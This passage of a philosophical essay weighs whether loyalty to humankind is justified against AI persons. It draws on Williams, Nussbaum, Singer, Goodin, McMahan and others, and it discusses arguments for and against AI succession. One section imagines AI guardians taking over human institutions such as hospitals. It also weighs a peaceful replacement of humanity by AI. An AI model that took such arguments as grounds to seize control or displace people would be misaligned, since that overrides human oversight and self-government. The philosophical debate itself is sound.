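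Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He says that if we discovered that half the people we know had always been made of silicon instead of carbon, we would probably not mind very much. Grau agrees, but he thinks the example shows only that the biologist's idea of a species has no moral importance. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and already carries values, and it would include the silicon neighbours. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, and by Grau's account she too denies that Williams had a simple biological idea in mind. On this view, loyalty to humankind doesn't depend on chromosomes, but biology also can't settle who belongs.

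Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest when an advanced being wants to kill them for the sake of a better world. Grau thinks this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Savulescu concedes a good deal on that question. He believes that moral status comes in degrees and that this gives cleverer people more of a right to live. He also says that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Few people would accept the first view in a hospital, where it would give cleverer patients priority.

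### Eating the dead, and other replies

Savulescu argues that our practices show what we really value, and gives the example of doctors letting people in a permanent vegetative state die. Grau replies that we also don't eat our dead, an example Cora Diamond discussed in 1978. A man who has died in a car crash can no longer suffer or lose anything, and he has no more of the properties of persons than a dead cow has. People still bury him and would be horrified at the idea of eating him. Diamond thinks that such customs are part of how we come to understand what a human being is, and don't follow from a prior judgment about anyone's abilities.

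Grau adds the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's example that we think a child has a right to learn a language but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not. McMahan, who like Singer judges individuals by their own properties, admits that it is hard to justify our customs about eating and burial in that way. He asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the customs. It could be either, since people have given up some customs that once seemed to them part of being human, such as duelling, though it would take a very strong argument to make them give up funerals.

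In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya also defends special concern for human beings. He holds that we have reasons to care about them that don't apply to other animals, and that they have rights against us that animals lack. Personism has most trouble with people born with severe cognitive disabilities. If reasoning and self-awareness are what count, a girl who will never have much of either may count for less than other children. Setiya's humanism respects her equal worth as a human being.

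These replies are strongest when the alternative to favouring humans is judging each human by ability, but they help much less when the nonhumans in question are persons. We might owe the disabled girl everything we owe other children and owe an AI person just as much. The customs Diamond cites don't settle the matter either, because people who refuse to eat their own dead would presumably also refuse to eat a visitor who had lived among them for years.

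Grau's own claims are modest. He finds the case for vegetarianism compelling, accepts that an animal's moral status could sometimes equal or exceed a human being's, and does not try to say when, or how much, being human should count. He thinks the dispute is ultimately a difference in sensibility between philosophers who will let a theory overturn common moral attitudes and those who will not.

A disagreement about reasons also underlies the quarrel. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what already moves her, including her loyalties and projects. Savulescu objects that this view permits anything, because parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that such parents may still come to care by reflecting. He adds that if some reasons hold regardless of what moves anyone, a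 reason to care about humanity could be one of them.

Williams's view of reasons limits what loyalty to humankind can demand. A researcher might welcome AI succession, and still welcome it after thinking as clearly as he could. On this view, he has no reason of loyalty to oppose it. The resisters may fight him, but they can't rightly tell him that he is ignoring a reason he has. Williams therefore explains well why people who care about humankind may act on that concern, but his view is a poor basis for a duty that binds every human being.

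### Coherent, but justified?

The story of the visitors shows that loyalty to one's species is a coherent idea. Resisters could explain what they were loyal to, and the visitors could understand them and feel the same about their own kind. Williams means only this when he calls the idea "entirely coherent". But people can act terribly on coherent ideas, as when a father kills his daughter out of loyalty to the family's honour.

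The comparison with the Basques cannot justify species loyalty either. It shows that species loyalty resembles a familiar kind of loyalty, but people disagree about that kind. An opponent of Basque separatism might think less of the resisters because of the comparison.

Many readers will side with the resisters against the benevolent rulers, but perhaps not out of loyalty to their species. Suppose the rulers were Swiss officials with an excellent record, and they proposed to remove, painlessly and without asking, whatever they found destabilising in Basque or Moroccan life. Most people would object just as strongly, saying that nobody had agreed to this or that the officials had no right to destroy a way of life. The visitors could understand both complaints. To test species loyalty alone, we would need visitors who ask permission, accept a refusal and leave human cultures alone. Suppose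 they only want some empty land that would benefit them as much as us. Someone who still wants human beings to have it is relying on species loyalty, but that preference is much weaker than the objection to the benevolent rulers.

Impartial moralists also have more grounds for opposing the removal of humanity than Williams acknowledges. Many of them think that nobody may kill innocent persons to improve the world. Someone asked to collaborate who believes this can refuse without suspecting herself of self-serving prejudice, because the same rule would protect the visitors from us. Williams's challenge is hardest for utilitarians, who must favor whichever outcome has the greater total welfare, and Singer accepts this implication.

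Williams could answer that demanding a justification from outside human life is the mistake he set out to expose. That is a fair answer to someone who speaks for the universe, but a less satisfactory one to another person. Williams says that human beings have had almost nobody to whom they must justify favouring their own kind, except a few human reformers. He also says that someone who thought the only question was how we should treat alien visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem, ethically as well as prudentially. AI systems can already argue, whether or not any of them is a person. If some are, "she's one of us" may explain to an AI person why a human rescuer left it behind, but it does not give it a reason to accept that.

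### Loyalists without the theory

Some writers on AI have reached much the same position without drawing on Williams. Nina Panickssery (2025), in *why i am not a successionist*, opposes the view that we should be happy for a superior AI to replace us. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and says biology has hardwired this preference in her. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people.

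In the discussion below her post, she adds that it would be strange to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, but she does expect them to share her wish that the species continue. This is again the agent-relative claim, and it puts all human beings on the same side.

One commenter replied that he worked hard to suppress his own hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him. He is right that a biological origin isn't enough to justify a preference. Panickssery's comparison with her family is more persuasive, but much of its force comes from the killing. Killing a family of strangers to replace them with better people would be just as wrong. The comparison would test partiality better if nobody died and people merely had fewer children each generation while AI persons took over their work. Panickssery would presumably still object, and then only her preference for her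 own kind could explain why.

Her loyalty is to a line of descent and everyone in it, more than to a kind of body, so it does not require human beings to stay as they are. She would accept very gradual change, with each generation endorsing and giving birth to the next, as happened when earlier apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas grow clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She says she could perhaps even accept descendants who had evolved inside a very fast computer simulation, provided that every generation in it had lived a life as real as ours. She values children for themselves, whether or not they have children of their own.

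*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, starts from a dispute about AI-generated art. Enthusiasts say that AI systems learn from pictures as human artists do, and so should be allowed to use them in the same way. Artists reply that the systems don't really learn. The writer notices that both sides assume that anything with human-like abilities should get human treatment, and disagrees. AI systems may have such abilities and still not be human, and the writer thinks that "at some point, the buck stops", so nobody needs to justify putting humans first.

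The writer applies this to the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who has suggested that humanity might make way for AI as parents make way for their children. If refusing is selfish, the writer says, then let us be selfish. The writer responds to the comparison with racism by saying that racism is bad because it diminishes the dignity of other humans. This response assumes that only humans have dignity, which critics of speciesism deny.

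Later the writer says that "human" means a little more than it seems to, and covers certain "people-y qualities" that are hard to define. Some animals share these qualities, and peaceful, artful and friendly aliens might too. This moves the writer some way towards personism, with a vaguer list of qualities than Singer's. A peaceful, artful and friendly AI person would seem to qualify as easily as the aliens. Williams's resister could welcome such aliens as neighbours and still rescue a human being before one of them. It is unclear from the essay whether the writer would do the same.

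## Cosmopolitan critics, and where their argument stops

Cosmopolitans reject Williams's view that loyalty to one's own kind needs no further justification. They think the Portuguese woman in the boat may put her compatriot first only if a rule that lets her do so is also good for Moroccans. Martha Nussbaum, Peter Singer and Robert Goodin have each argued against ordinary national partiality. They had foreigners in mind, but much of what they say counts equally against favouring a species.

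### Nussbaum's citizen of the world

Nussbaum (1994) opens *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* with a novel by Rabindranath Tagore. Its heroine, Bimala, loves the slogan "Hail Motherland" and finds her husband Nikhil dull because he will serve his country but worships only what is right. Nussbaum sides with Nikhil. She was answering the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had urged Americans to take pride in a shared national identity. She wanted schools to teach that people owe their first allegiance to the community of all human beings, and that a person's country of birth is an accident.

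People who defend shared national values usually want those values to unite citizens across race, class and religion. Nussbaum asks why the values should stop applying at the border, and why people from China should become our fellows as soon as they live in the United States if they were not our fellows before. She also thinks national pride undermines the unity it is meant to create. Someone who says "I am an Indian first" can easily go on to say that he is a Hindu first, or an upper-caste landlord first.

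Miller could answer the question about China by pointing out that a woman who moves from Shanghai to Chicago begins to pay American taxes and obey American laws. This explains why Americans might owe her more than they did before, but it doesn't excuse indifference to her sister in Shanghai, which was Nussbaum's main complaint.

Nussbaum never asked people to give up their local ties. She borrows an image from the Stoics, ancient philosophers who pictured each person at the centre of a series of circles. The nearest circle holds the family, the next ones neighbours and compatriots, and the widest all humanity. Our task is to draw the outer circles towards the centre. Parents may still give their own children far more care than other people's, because children generally do better that way. In 1994 Nussbaum thought the best justification for giving special care to those near us was that everyone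 benefits when people do so.

In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) withdraws two claims she had tentatively endorsed: that duties to humanity always come first, and that duties to particular people are only local ways of carrying out duties to everyone. She had come to think that a liberal state should not rest on a doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject, and many religious and secular outlooks reject this one because they value particular loves for their own sake. Reading the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius had also persuaded her that life without such loves is empty for most of us. She accepts some strong duties to humanity and then asks how far people may devote themselves to the people and places they love. She also defends patriotism, on the grounds that liberal democracies give people a say in the laws they live under and cannot last without their citizens'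 affection.

Her later view leaves room for loyalty to humankind, though she doesn't say so. Someone could accept strong duties of justice to every person, including AI persons, and still be especially devoted to human beings. But her reason for allowing particular loves applies only weakly here. Many people would find life empty without their family, and some without their country, but few would find it empty without a love for eight billion strangers.

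### Singer's test

In *Outsiders*, Singer collects statements about whom people should favour. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reported that people felt bound to show special kindness to family, friends, neighbours and compatriots, and perhaps to their own race. A Nazi speech limits decency to "members of our blood". The psychologist Lewis Petrinovich, defending human dominion over animals, names "children, kin, neighbors, and species" as moral boundaries. Since racial partiality once seemed obviously right to many people and no longer does, Singer concludes that feeling sure of a special duty doesn't justify it. He proposes accepting a special duty only if we can justify doing so from an impartial standpoint.

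The test applies to general practices, so a mother need not calculate before she feeds her son. Parental love passes because Singer thinks that suppressing it would cause guilt and misery, and that children do better with loving parents than with paid staff. In the more radical of the early Israeli kibbutzim, children lived together in a children's house and parents were not supposed to show special affection for their own, but mothers crept in at night to kiss them. Friendship passes because few people can live happily without it, and gratitude passes because it rewards cooperation. A distant cousin has a special claim only where relatives have a system of mutual help, as in parts of rural India. Racial partiality fails because it has done enormous harm and little good, and desegregation in the American South showed that people can unlearn it.

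Singer also finds little impartial justification for favoring compatriots. He grants that there are some reasons to worry more about inequality within a country than between countries. Large differences in wealth can damage political equality among fellow citizens, for instance. But he thinks it is more urgent to help people who lack food and basic medicine, and most of them live abroad. A thousand dollars would barely support a family for a month in a rich country, but it is three times the average annual income in some poor ones.

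Singer does not apply the test to species in *Outsiders*. If we apply it, with AI persons as the outsiders, it is unclear whether partiality for humans passes. Parental love passes because people can hardly suppress it and because it does good that nothing else could do. Nobody knows how hard it would be to stop favouring humans over AI persons. Singer remarks that, outside wars and other crises, few people feel moved to help compatriots merely because they are compatriots. The feeling for fellow humans is probably no stronger. It is also unclear what good this partiality would do that families and friendships don't already do. Perhaps humans look after one another better than anyone else could, because they know what hunger and grief are like. That would be an argument from efficiency, and Goodin has worked out what such arguments imply.

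### Goodin's assigned responsibility

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, begins by observing that special treatment for compatriots is sometimes worse treatment, though we tend to assume it is better. A state may do many things to its citizens that it may not do to foreigners. It may conscript its citizens, tax what they earn abroad, and dam a river to the disadvantage of its own farmers downstream. American law limited the liability of nuclear plant operators to $560 million. Goodin points out that if a reactor near Detroit had polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for the Canadian victims.

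So shared nationality can't simply strengthen all the duties people have to one another, because then the duty not to harm compatriots would be stronger too. Treating a nation as a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for help, could explain this pattern. But such a club would have to admit guest workers who contribute more than they receive, and it would have no place for people born with disabilities so severe that they will never contribute. States often exclude those workers. They do include the disabled people, and Goodin thinks they should.

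He therefore proposes what he calls the assigned responsibility model. It has four steps:

- Everyone has the same general duties towards everyone else.
- People carry out some of these duties better if particular agents take charge of particular people.
- Conventions, historical accidents or explicit decisions therefore assign each person to a protector.
- The protector's special duty gets all its moral force from the general duties it helps to carry out.

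In Goodin's view, national boundaries match people with protectors, much as a hospital assigns doctors to patients. Patients do better when each has an assigned doctor than when every doctor divides her time equally among all of them. Similarly, on a crowded beach, the lifeguard should go to a drowning swimmer, because a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way. She has a special duty to the swimmer, but only because someone gave her the job. On this view, Portugal looks after the Portuguese and Morocco looks after Moroccans, but neither group is special in any deeper sense.

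Goodin's argument justifies less priority for compatriots than most patriots want. A refugee whom no state protects is like a patient the hospital forgot to assign to a doctor, so all states share responsibility for her. A state may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone else also has a competent protector. If some states have too few resources for the people in their care, other states should help them, or the world should reassign responsibility for those people. Goodin concludes that as things stand it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to put compatriots first.

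Singer thinks even Goodin's argument is too gentle, because it ends with what states should do. Even before states share resources fairly, individuals in rich countries can send their own money where it will do more good.

Nussbaum's later work suggests the opposite complaint. In *Is There Such a Thing as an Ethics of Cosmopolitanism?*, she criticises the Stoics for treating local attachments as, at best, a way of delegating a general duty, "chosen for efficiency reasons". She thinks such attachments help people pursue justice but are also valuable in themselves. Goodin's model is open to much the same criticism. He can reply that he is explaining what compatriots owe one another and does not object to their affection. But a patriot who believes that her affection is itself a source of duties will not accept this reply.

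### Reason, feeling or being human

Cosmopolitans have to say what entitles a person to equal concern. If it is reason or the capacity to feel, they cannot limit that concern to humans, because other beings may have the same capacity. If it is being human, they can, but then their view is a wider form of patriotism, and they need to explain why the boundary of the species matters when national borders do not.

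In her 1994 essay, Nussbaum says our first allegiance is to the community of human beings, but she also follows the Stoics in saying that we owe respect to the "fundamental ingredients" of humanity, reason and moral capacity. Foreigners are human and have these capacities, so she did not need to decide whether we owe allegiance to humans or to any being with the capacities. An AI person would reason, and might make moral choices, without being human.

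One could defend the human border with an argument that an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, makes on Nussbaum's behalf: we are only accidentally Indian or Swiss, but essentially human. The essay calls this the strongest statement of the cosmopolitan ideal. The argument works against nationalists because it points to something that a Swiss and an Indian share, but it doesn't justify excluding AI persons. Perhaps we could not have existed without being human, but an AI person could presumably not have existed without being an AI, and we can't infer from either fact whose interests matter more.

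The older cosmopolitans mostly based membership in the moral community on reason. Kant imagined a "kingdom of ends" that unites all rational beings. He thought that we owe nothing directly to animals, and that cruelty to a dog is wrong because it makes people crueller to one another. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2018), Nussbaum objects to basing moral concern on rational and moral capacities. In *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, she adds that the tradition leaves out animals, and in some versions people with severe cognitive disabilities, and that any modern version must correct this. According to the magazine America (2019), she corrects it by basing rights on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. She writes that the gates of the cosmic city "must be open to all". Singer also starts from the capacity to suffer and enjoy, which is why he could tell Williams that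 he would side with whoever was right.

Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans*, a reply to Nussbaum's 1994 essay, comes closer to limiting moral concern to humans. It recommends the international doctrine of human rights as a basis for moral education. People hold these rights as human beings, so anyone who treats them as the whole of morality leaves out everyone who isn't human. Goodin doesn't commit himself on this point. He says that we have general duties to others "merely because they are people", and in 1988 he had no reason to ask whether a machine could be one of them.

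Cosmopolitans who base moral standing on reason would also include different AI systems from those who base it on sentience. A system might argue about justice, keep its promises and plan for the next century without feeling anything. Kant's kingdom of ends would seem to include it, but a morality based on sentience would not. A morality based on sentience would include a system that suffered but understood very little, while Kant's kingdom would seem to exclude it. An AI person that both reasons and feels qualifies on either basis, so cosmopolitans who rely on either have to count its interests equally with ours.

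Cosmopolitans who treat being human as the membership that matters are not contradicting themselves. They could say, with Williams, that humans matter to us and that no further justification is needed. But a Portuguese nationalist could then say the same about the Portuguese, and the cosmopolitans would lose their best argument against him. Nussbaum's later view avoids this problem by allowing loyalty to both nation and humankind within the limits of justice, but it gives up the cosmopolitanism she defended in 1994.

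### More competent guardians

Goodin did not write about AI, so applying his model to it is a further step. Under the model, human institutions should look after human beings only as long as they are the best agents for the job. If AI systems could do it better, the responsibility should pass to them. The agent need not belong to the same species as the people it looks after, just as a lifeguard need not come from the swimmer's village. The AI systems would not even have to be persons, because the argument depends on how well they would care for people, not on what anyone owes them.

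Goodin's cautions would slow the handover. He thinks a community may always reconsider whom it appoints as lifeguard, but not in the middle of a rescue, and that bystanders should not interfere unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent. An AI system that could run Portugal's hospitals slightly better than the health ministry would not be entitled to seize them. But if several thousand patients died every year from mistakes the system would not make, the Portuguese would have a strong reason to appoint it, and the ministers' being human would be no reason to keep them.

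The model's implications for self-government are harder to state. Critics told Goodin that on his view a very poor country might as well volunteer to become a rich country's colony. He answered that this follows only if its citizens have no very strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power looks after them instead of exploiting them. Human beings could similarly tell AI guardians that if people want to govern themselves, a guardian who ignores this is doing the job badly. This is a good answer, but it makes self-government one human interest among several, and a sufficiently bad human government could do people more harm than self-government is worth to them. MacIntyre's patriot, by contrast, would object to the guardians however well they did the job.

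The model would protect AI persons too. If no institution were responsible for their interests, they would be in the same position as refugees, and every government would share responsibility for them. Human governments could not then press human claims against them as hard as possible and defend this as a fair division of labour.

### The impartial case for AI succession

Unlike guardians, AI succession might leave no human beings in the world. Yet some people who try to be impartial think we should oppose it less than we do. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its longtermist members give great weight to the far future and have made preventing human extinction a priority.

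In *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, JKM (2026) accuses these longtermists of assuming a special status for humans, against their own principles. JKM writes that the importance of preserving humanity "isn't obvious under an impartial view". People might spread factory farming to other planets or create digital beings that suffer, and JKM guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of factory farms. Longtermists also want to prevent AI systems from taking control of the future, which JKM says assumes that humans would use that control better. Current AI systems seem nicer than people to JKM, who admits that they might not stay nice once they had power.

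Unlike most guests at the symposium on AI succession, JKM doesn't welcome the prospect. JKM still wants humans to flourish but would give higher priority to the welfare of digital minds, which could exist in enormous numbers. One reader answered that he was happy for longtermists to be biased towards humans. JKM was disappointed and asked, "if EA can't be impartial, then who can?"

Matthew Barnett, a utilitarian who has written for the same movement, goes further. He thinks future AI systems will probably have interests that matter morally, and that it is arbitrary to discount those interests because the systems run on silicon or came from training instead of evolution. He calls human extinction a devastating tragedy because eight billion people would die. But he disagrees with the many longtermists who believe it would also destroy nearly all the value of the future, because an AI civilisation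 could carry on and might be just as valuable. He therefore rejects the idea that slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice.

One sacrifice he has in mind is a pause in AI development. He estimates that if a pause delayed medical progress by ten years, about a billion people might die who could have lived. That seems too high. Around 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could have prevented every death, the toll over a decade would be about 600 million. Still, 60 million deaths would be a very large loss.

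Barnett also challenges people who admit to being partial. He asks why, if they may be partial, they should favour the species over the people now alive, or over themselves. He thinks rapid AI progress offers the living their best chance of escaping old age. A defender of the species can reply that many people care about their great-grandchildren's world as well as their own lives, but she still has to decide how much risk the living should bear for that world.

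Barnett suspects that such partiality explains much of the resistance to his view, though he admits to having exaggerated the point a little. To test this, he asked his Twitter followers which immigrants they would accept through a portal from another universe: humans very like us, people who cared only about their families, or people who cared only about making paper clips. In the early results, most preferred the ordinary humans. But all the immigrants looked and acted human, so the preference could easily have come from concern about their values. One critic said he would rather have altruistic aliens than humans devoted to paper clips. Barnett also counts it as partiality when people assume humans are unusually ethical without good evidence. But a person could correct that mistake about what humans are like and still feel loyal to them.

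### Impartial reasons to resist

Someone who counts all persons equally can still oppose AI succession, partly because nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. If they can't, and sentience is what matters, replacing humanity with them would leave a world full of activity that mattered to no one.

Uncertainty about whether AI systems can feel doesn't by itself defeat the case for succession. Let the value of a future with humans be 1. Let the value of a future with AI systems in our place be *v* if they can feel and 0 if they can't, and let *p* be the probability that they can. A utilitarian who must choose once and for all should prefer the AI systems if *p* × *v* is greater than 1. If *p* is 0.2, *v* must be more than 5. But some utilitarians think that digital minds could be so numerous and happy that *v* would be in the thousands, and they would choose the AI systems even if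 *p* were 0.01. The uncertainty is a stronger objection if *v* might be negative, since AI systems that could feel might also be miserable.

People who are alive now have claims of their own. Most impartial moralities forbid killing innocent people to make room for happier ones, and Barnett says he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anybody else by force. Unlike possible AI persons, living humans have plans that we could frustrate. These claims weigh strongly against a violent succession, but only weakly against a peaceful one in which people freely decide to have no children and the last of them die of old age.

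Impartial philosophers disagree about such an ending. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so they would find nothing bad in it. Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable for everyone to refuse to have children, because so much future happiness would be lost. But if happy AI persons took our place, that happiness would not be lost, and a follower of Sidgwick would have no reason to object.

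Irreversibility is a better reason to resist. If humanity delays AI succession, it can still choose it later, but extinction can't be undone. Suppose again that *p* is 0.2 and *v* is 10. Replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If people first find out whether AI systems can feel, and give way only if they can, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Waiting is better as long as the delay itself lowers expected value by less than 0.8. JKM's essay lists keeping our options open among the ways to improve the future, so even a critic of human bias can accept this argument.

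Barnett objects that people might waste the extra time, or use it to entrench human dominance, and that governments could enforce a long pause only through surveillance and coercion. These downsides of waiting could exceed 0.8. The argument also depends on research eventually showing whether AI systems can feel, which may never happen.

The same concern would count against some policies that put humans first. If a government built AI persons so that they could never refuse an order, later generations might find that as hard to undo as an extinction. The argument also doesn't favour human beings as such. If AI persons had already inherited the Earth and were wondering whether to make way for some new kind of mind, they would have the same reason to wait.

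## Whether shared species is more like family, nation or race

Most people would let a father favour his own son without asking for an impartial reason, but would reject any reason a landlord gave for favouring white tenants. McMahan describes a range of ties between these extremes, and nationality falls somewhere in the middle because it inspires both self-sacrifice and hostility to outsiders. Loyalty to humankind needs little defence if shared species belongs near family on this range, but even its mildest forms are suspect if shared species belongs near race.

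### Why likeness is not enough

Members of a nation or a species have many similarities, which draw them together. McMahan asks which similarities could give people a reason to favour one another. He thinks two *Star Trek* fans have a stronger tie than two Chicago Bulls fans, because a taste for *Star Trek* usually goes with deeper interests, while a Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon support the Rockets.

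McMahan uses racism to explain a difficulty that arises even when people favour others for important likenesses. As Williams also noticed, racists usually treat skin colour as a sign of intelligence or character. But every race includes people with these virtues and people without them. So a racist who favours people of one race relies either on skin colour, which they all share but which doesn't matter, or on virtues that matter but that they don't all share.

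Nationalists who appeal to national character face the same choice. A common upbringing makes compatriots somewhat alike, but it also teaches them to admire the character they share, so their admiration is poor evidence that the character is admirable.

McMahan's argument about race and nationality extends easily to humankind. All human beings have human genes, but it is hard to see why genes should matter. Reasoning and a sense of justice do matter, but some human beings never develop them, and AI persons would be able to reason too.

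McMahan also argues that shared values cannot create duties because people can change their values. This argument is less effective against shared species, since people cannot change their species. He therefore needs another reason to deny that this tie matters much.

### "Only minimal moral significance"

McMahan (2005) argues in *Our Fellow Creatures* that shared species is a purely biological relation, like shared race. He says it is not a close or personal relation, and it does not consist in shared values, because people with the most severe cognitive disabilities cannot share our values any more than animals can. That leaves ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed as the basis of the relation.

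In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan allows that if the biological part of parenthood matters in itself, perhaps shared species does too. But he says shared species would then have "only minimal moral significance", hardly more than shared race. Grau (2015) quotes this passage in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*.

Suppose a man learns that he has a grown daughter from a sperm donation, and that she needs a kidney. Many people would think he has slightly more reason to help her than to help a stranger. If they are right, biological ties give some reason for partiality. But this tie weakens with distance, and two people picked at random are very distant cousins. It also extends beyond our species, since chimpanzees are even more distant cousins. A reason based on ancestry would therefore favour both humans and chimpanzees over AI persons.

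McMahan also shows that a special relation gives people little protection from outsiders. He imagines Martians, who are moral agents, meeting a woman whose mental capacities are no greater than an animal's. If humans should treat her better than an animal only because she is one of them, the Martians don't share that reason. They might owe her some care out of respect for the humans who love her, as they would owe care to somebody's pet. Anyone who thinks they owe her more believes that she has a higher status than an animal, and not only a special relation to other humans.

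Some philosophers claim a higher status for her because she belongs to a kind whose normal members can reason. McMahan answers by asking us to suppose that all human beings are born sinful and deserve hell, except for one woman whom God created without sin. A just God would judge this woman by her own character rather than that of her kind.

Grau objects that McMahan, like Savulescu, considers only the biologist's idea of a species. People use the everyday idea of a human being to move one another. Someone arguing against nationalism says "But we are all human beings!" rather than "We all have the capacities necessary for personhood." Grau thinks it can matter that a disabled child belongs to a kind whose members usually share a language and a culture, even if she will never share them. Otherwise it is hard to explain why we think she has suffered a misfortune and a chimpanzee with the same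 abilities has not.

Grau is right that people care about more than genes. But the plea he quotes gets much of its appeal from overcoming narrower loyalties. Someone who makes it on behalf of a foreigner is asking the listener to care about more people, whereas someone who used it to justify leaving an AI person behind would be asking the listener to care about fewer. Having a rich everyday meaning also doesn't distinguish species from race, because people have attached many values to race too. Grau himself says he does not take race to be a purely biological concept.

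McMahan considers whether partiality for humans might be justified by its effects. In *The ethics of killing*, McMahan writes that national solidarity often depends on caricatures of other nations, and that this led to atrocities in the former Yugoslavia. Partiality for our species makes people kinder to humans with severe disabilities, but it also makes them indifferent to animals, and far more animals suffer than disabled people benefit. Grau replies that defenders of species loyalty need not defend most of that suffering. Grau himself need not, but McMahan is asking about the attitude most people actually have. McMahan does count too few beneficiaries, since refugees and famine victims also gain when strangers see them as fellow human beings, but the animals that suffer still greatly outnumber the people who benefit.

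### What a family gives its members

In *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots*, the philosophers Brighouse and Swift ask what people get from a relationship that they could not get in another way. They call these benefits relationship goods. Partiality can be justified if people must show it to have the relationship and enjoy its goods. If a father divided his evenings equally among all the children in town, his daughter would not really have a father, and no fair distribution of evenings could replace what she missed.

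Brighouse and Swift find two large differences between families and nations. First, children are born helpless and benefit from sensing that particular adults have the job of looking after them, and adults benefit from doing that job. A nation would give people something as important only if they could not have basic order and security without it, which Brighouse and Swift doubt. Second, family members usually love one another, and it is valuable to have your life made better by someone who loves you, while compatriots mostly don't know each other. Brighouse and Swift treat love as the weaker consideration even within families, so the comparison with nations depends mainly on care.

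They add that the value of a relationship never determines by itself what its members may do for each other, because other people value their own families and nations just as much, and some people lack what they need to survive.

Brighouse and Swift notice that much of what Miller says about nations could describe a single global political community, but don't explore the idea. If we extend their approach to the species, humankind does worse than a nation on both counts, since it doesn't put anybody in charge of a particular child, and nobody loves eight billion people. Until now, every child has depended on human carers, but on particular ones. Suppose a girl's parents die and an AI person brings her up, teaches her to read and sits with her when she is ill. The goods that justify partiality in a family would then tie her to the AI person, not to a human stranger in another city.

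Shared species does resemble a family in one respect, since nobody has to earn a place in either. McMahan cites Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz's view that national membership gives people a more secure sense of belonging when it doesn't depend on their accomplishments. That security could become important if AI persons were better than humans at most kinds of work. A translator who lost her job to one would lose much of her standing, but she would still belong to the human species.

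McMahan accepts that unchosen ties can matter, but he distrusts them outside the family. Membership in a race also comes by birth, and he observes that such groups may cling to claims of superiority more desperately when the claims are indefensible. He recalls an Agatha Christie novel in which the heroine loses all pity for a German spy after learning that the spy is English by birth. Most people think that emigrants can change their loyalties, and nobody calls Einstein a traitor for helping the United States against Germany. Human beings cannot emigrate from their species, so if birth alone created a duty of loyalty to humankind, even a woman who had spent her whole life among AI persons could never be free of it.

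### Gomberg's comparison and Qi's compromise

Paul Gomberg places even nationality at the bad end of the range, alongside race, as the title of Gomberg (1990), *Patriotism is like racism*, indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who oppose all patriotism, not only its aggressive forms.

The choices of two landlords show how closely national partiality can resemble racial partiality. Each landlord has two equally good applicants for a flat. The first chooses a Portuguese applicant over a Moroccan one because she is his compatriot, and the second chooses a white applicant over a black one because she is white. Neither thinks the rejected applicant is worth less, and both agree that other landlords may favour their own. Yet most people would condemn the second landlord, so the first has to explain how his choice is different.

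He could say that the Portuguese pay taxes together and live under the same laws, whereas white people as such have no common institutions. Hurka's test of a shared history would support him, but only in favouring people who have actually shared those institutions, regardless of their citizenship.

A landlord who preferred humans to AI persons would have less justification. Humankind has few common institutions, and an AI person might work in the city and pay taxes there. He could point out that racial partiality is especially bad because it adds to a long history of domination, and that humans have no such history with AI persons. That difference is real, but it could disappear within a generation if humans kept AI persons in servitude. Shared species is currently closer to race than to nationality in how much it gives people to do together. It would become more like nationality if people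 built institutions in which all of humankind took part.

Qi (2016), in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, defends a modest position that he calls mitigated speciesism. He agrees that belonging to the same species in the biological sense would not matter. But he thinks the relation includes more, such as self-consciousness, rational autonomy, common values and social bonds, whether actual or potential. Understood in this way, it gives human beings special obligations to one another, as family does, but with three limits:

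- The interests must be comparable. A parent may give the last piece of cake to his own child when another child wants it equally, but not when the other child is starving.
- The resources must be private. An official may not give a public job to her son over a better candidate, and humans may not destroy all natural habitats for their own benefit, because these are public resources for every species.
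- The obligation must be to help. A man who murders his neighbour's wife does nothing less wrong because he has spared his own.

Within these limits, Qi thinks a person should feed a starving human before an equally hungry animal. He considers the objection that the same argument would allow mild racism or sexism, and replies that these might not be so bad either if people kept to the limits. His example is a woman who can save only one of two drowning children and chooses the girl.

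Qi's example makes his reply look better than it is. A white man who always saves the white child when two children are drowning uses no public resources, harms nobody and chooses only between equal interests, but most people would still find his habit repugnant. Qi's limits prevent the worst harms of partiality, but they don't show that the tie behind it is good.

He relies for that on his richer idea of shared species, which fits AI persons better than he may have intended. They would be self-conscious and rational, and some might share our values and have bonds with us. The limit on public resources would also be demanding if applied to AI persons. A government that gave electricity to humans before AI persons with equal needs would be showing the favoritism that Qi forbids officials to show their relatives.

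### Groups made by the toss of a coin

The dot experiments that McMahan cites come from the psychologist Henri Tajfel, who reported them in 1970. The experimenters labelled schoolboys in Bristol as overestimators or underestimators, but actually assigned the labels at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys could not give themselves anything, but most gave more to members of their own group.

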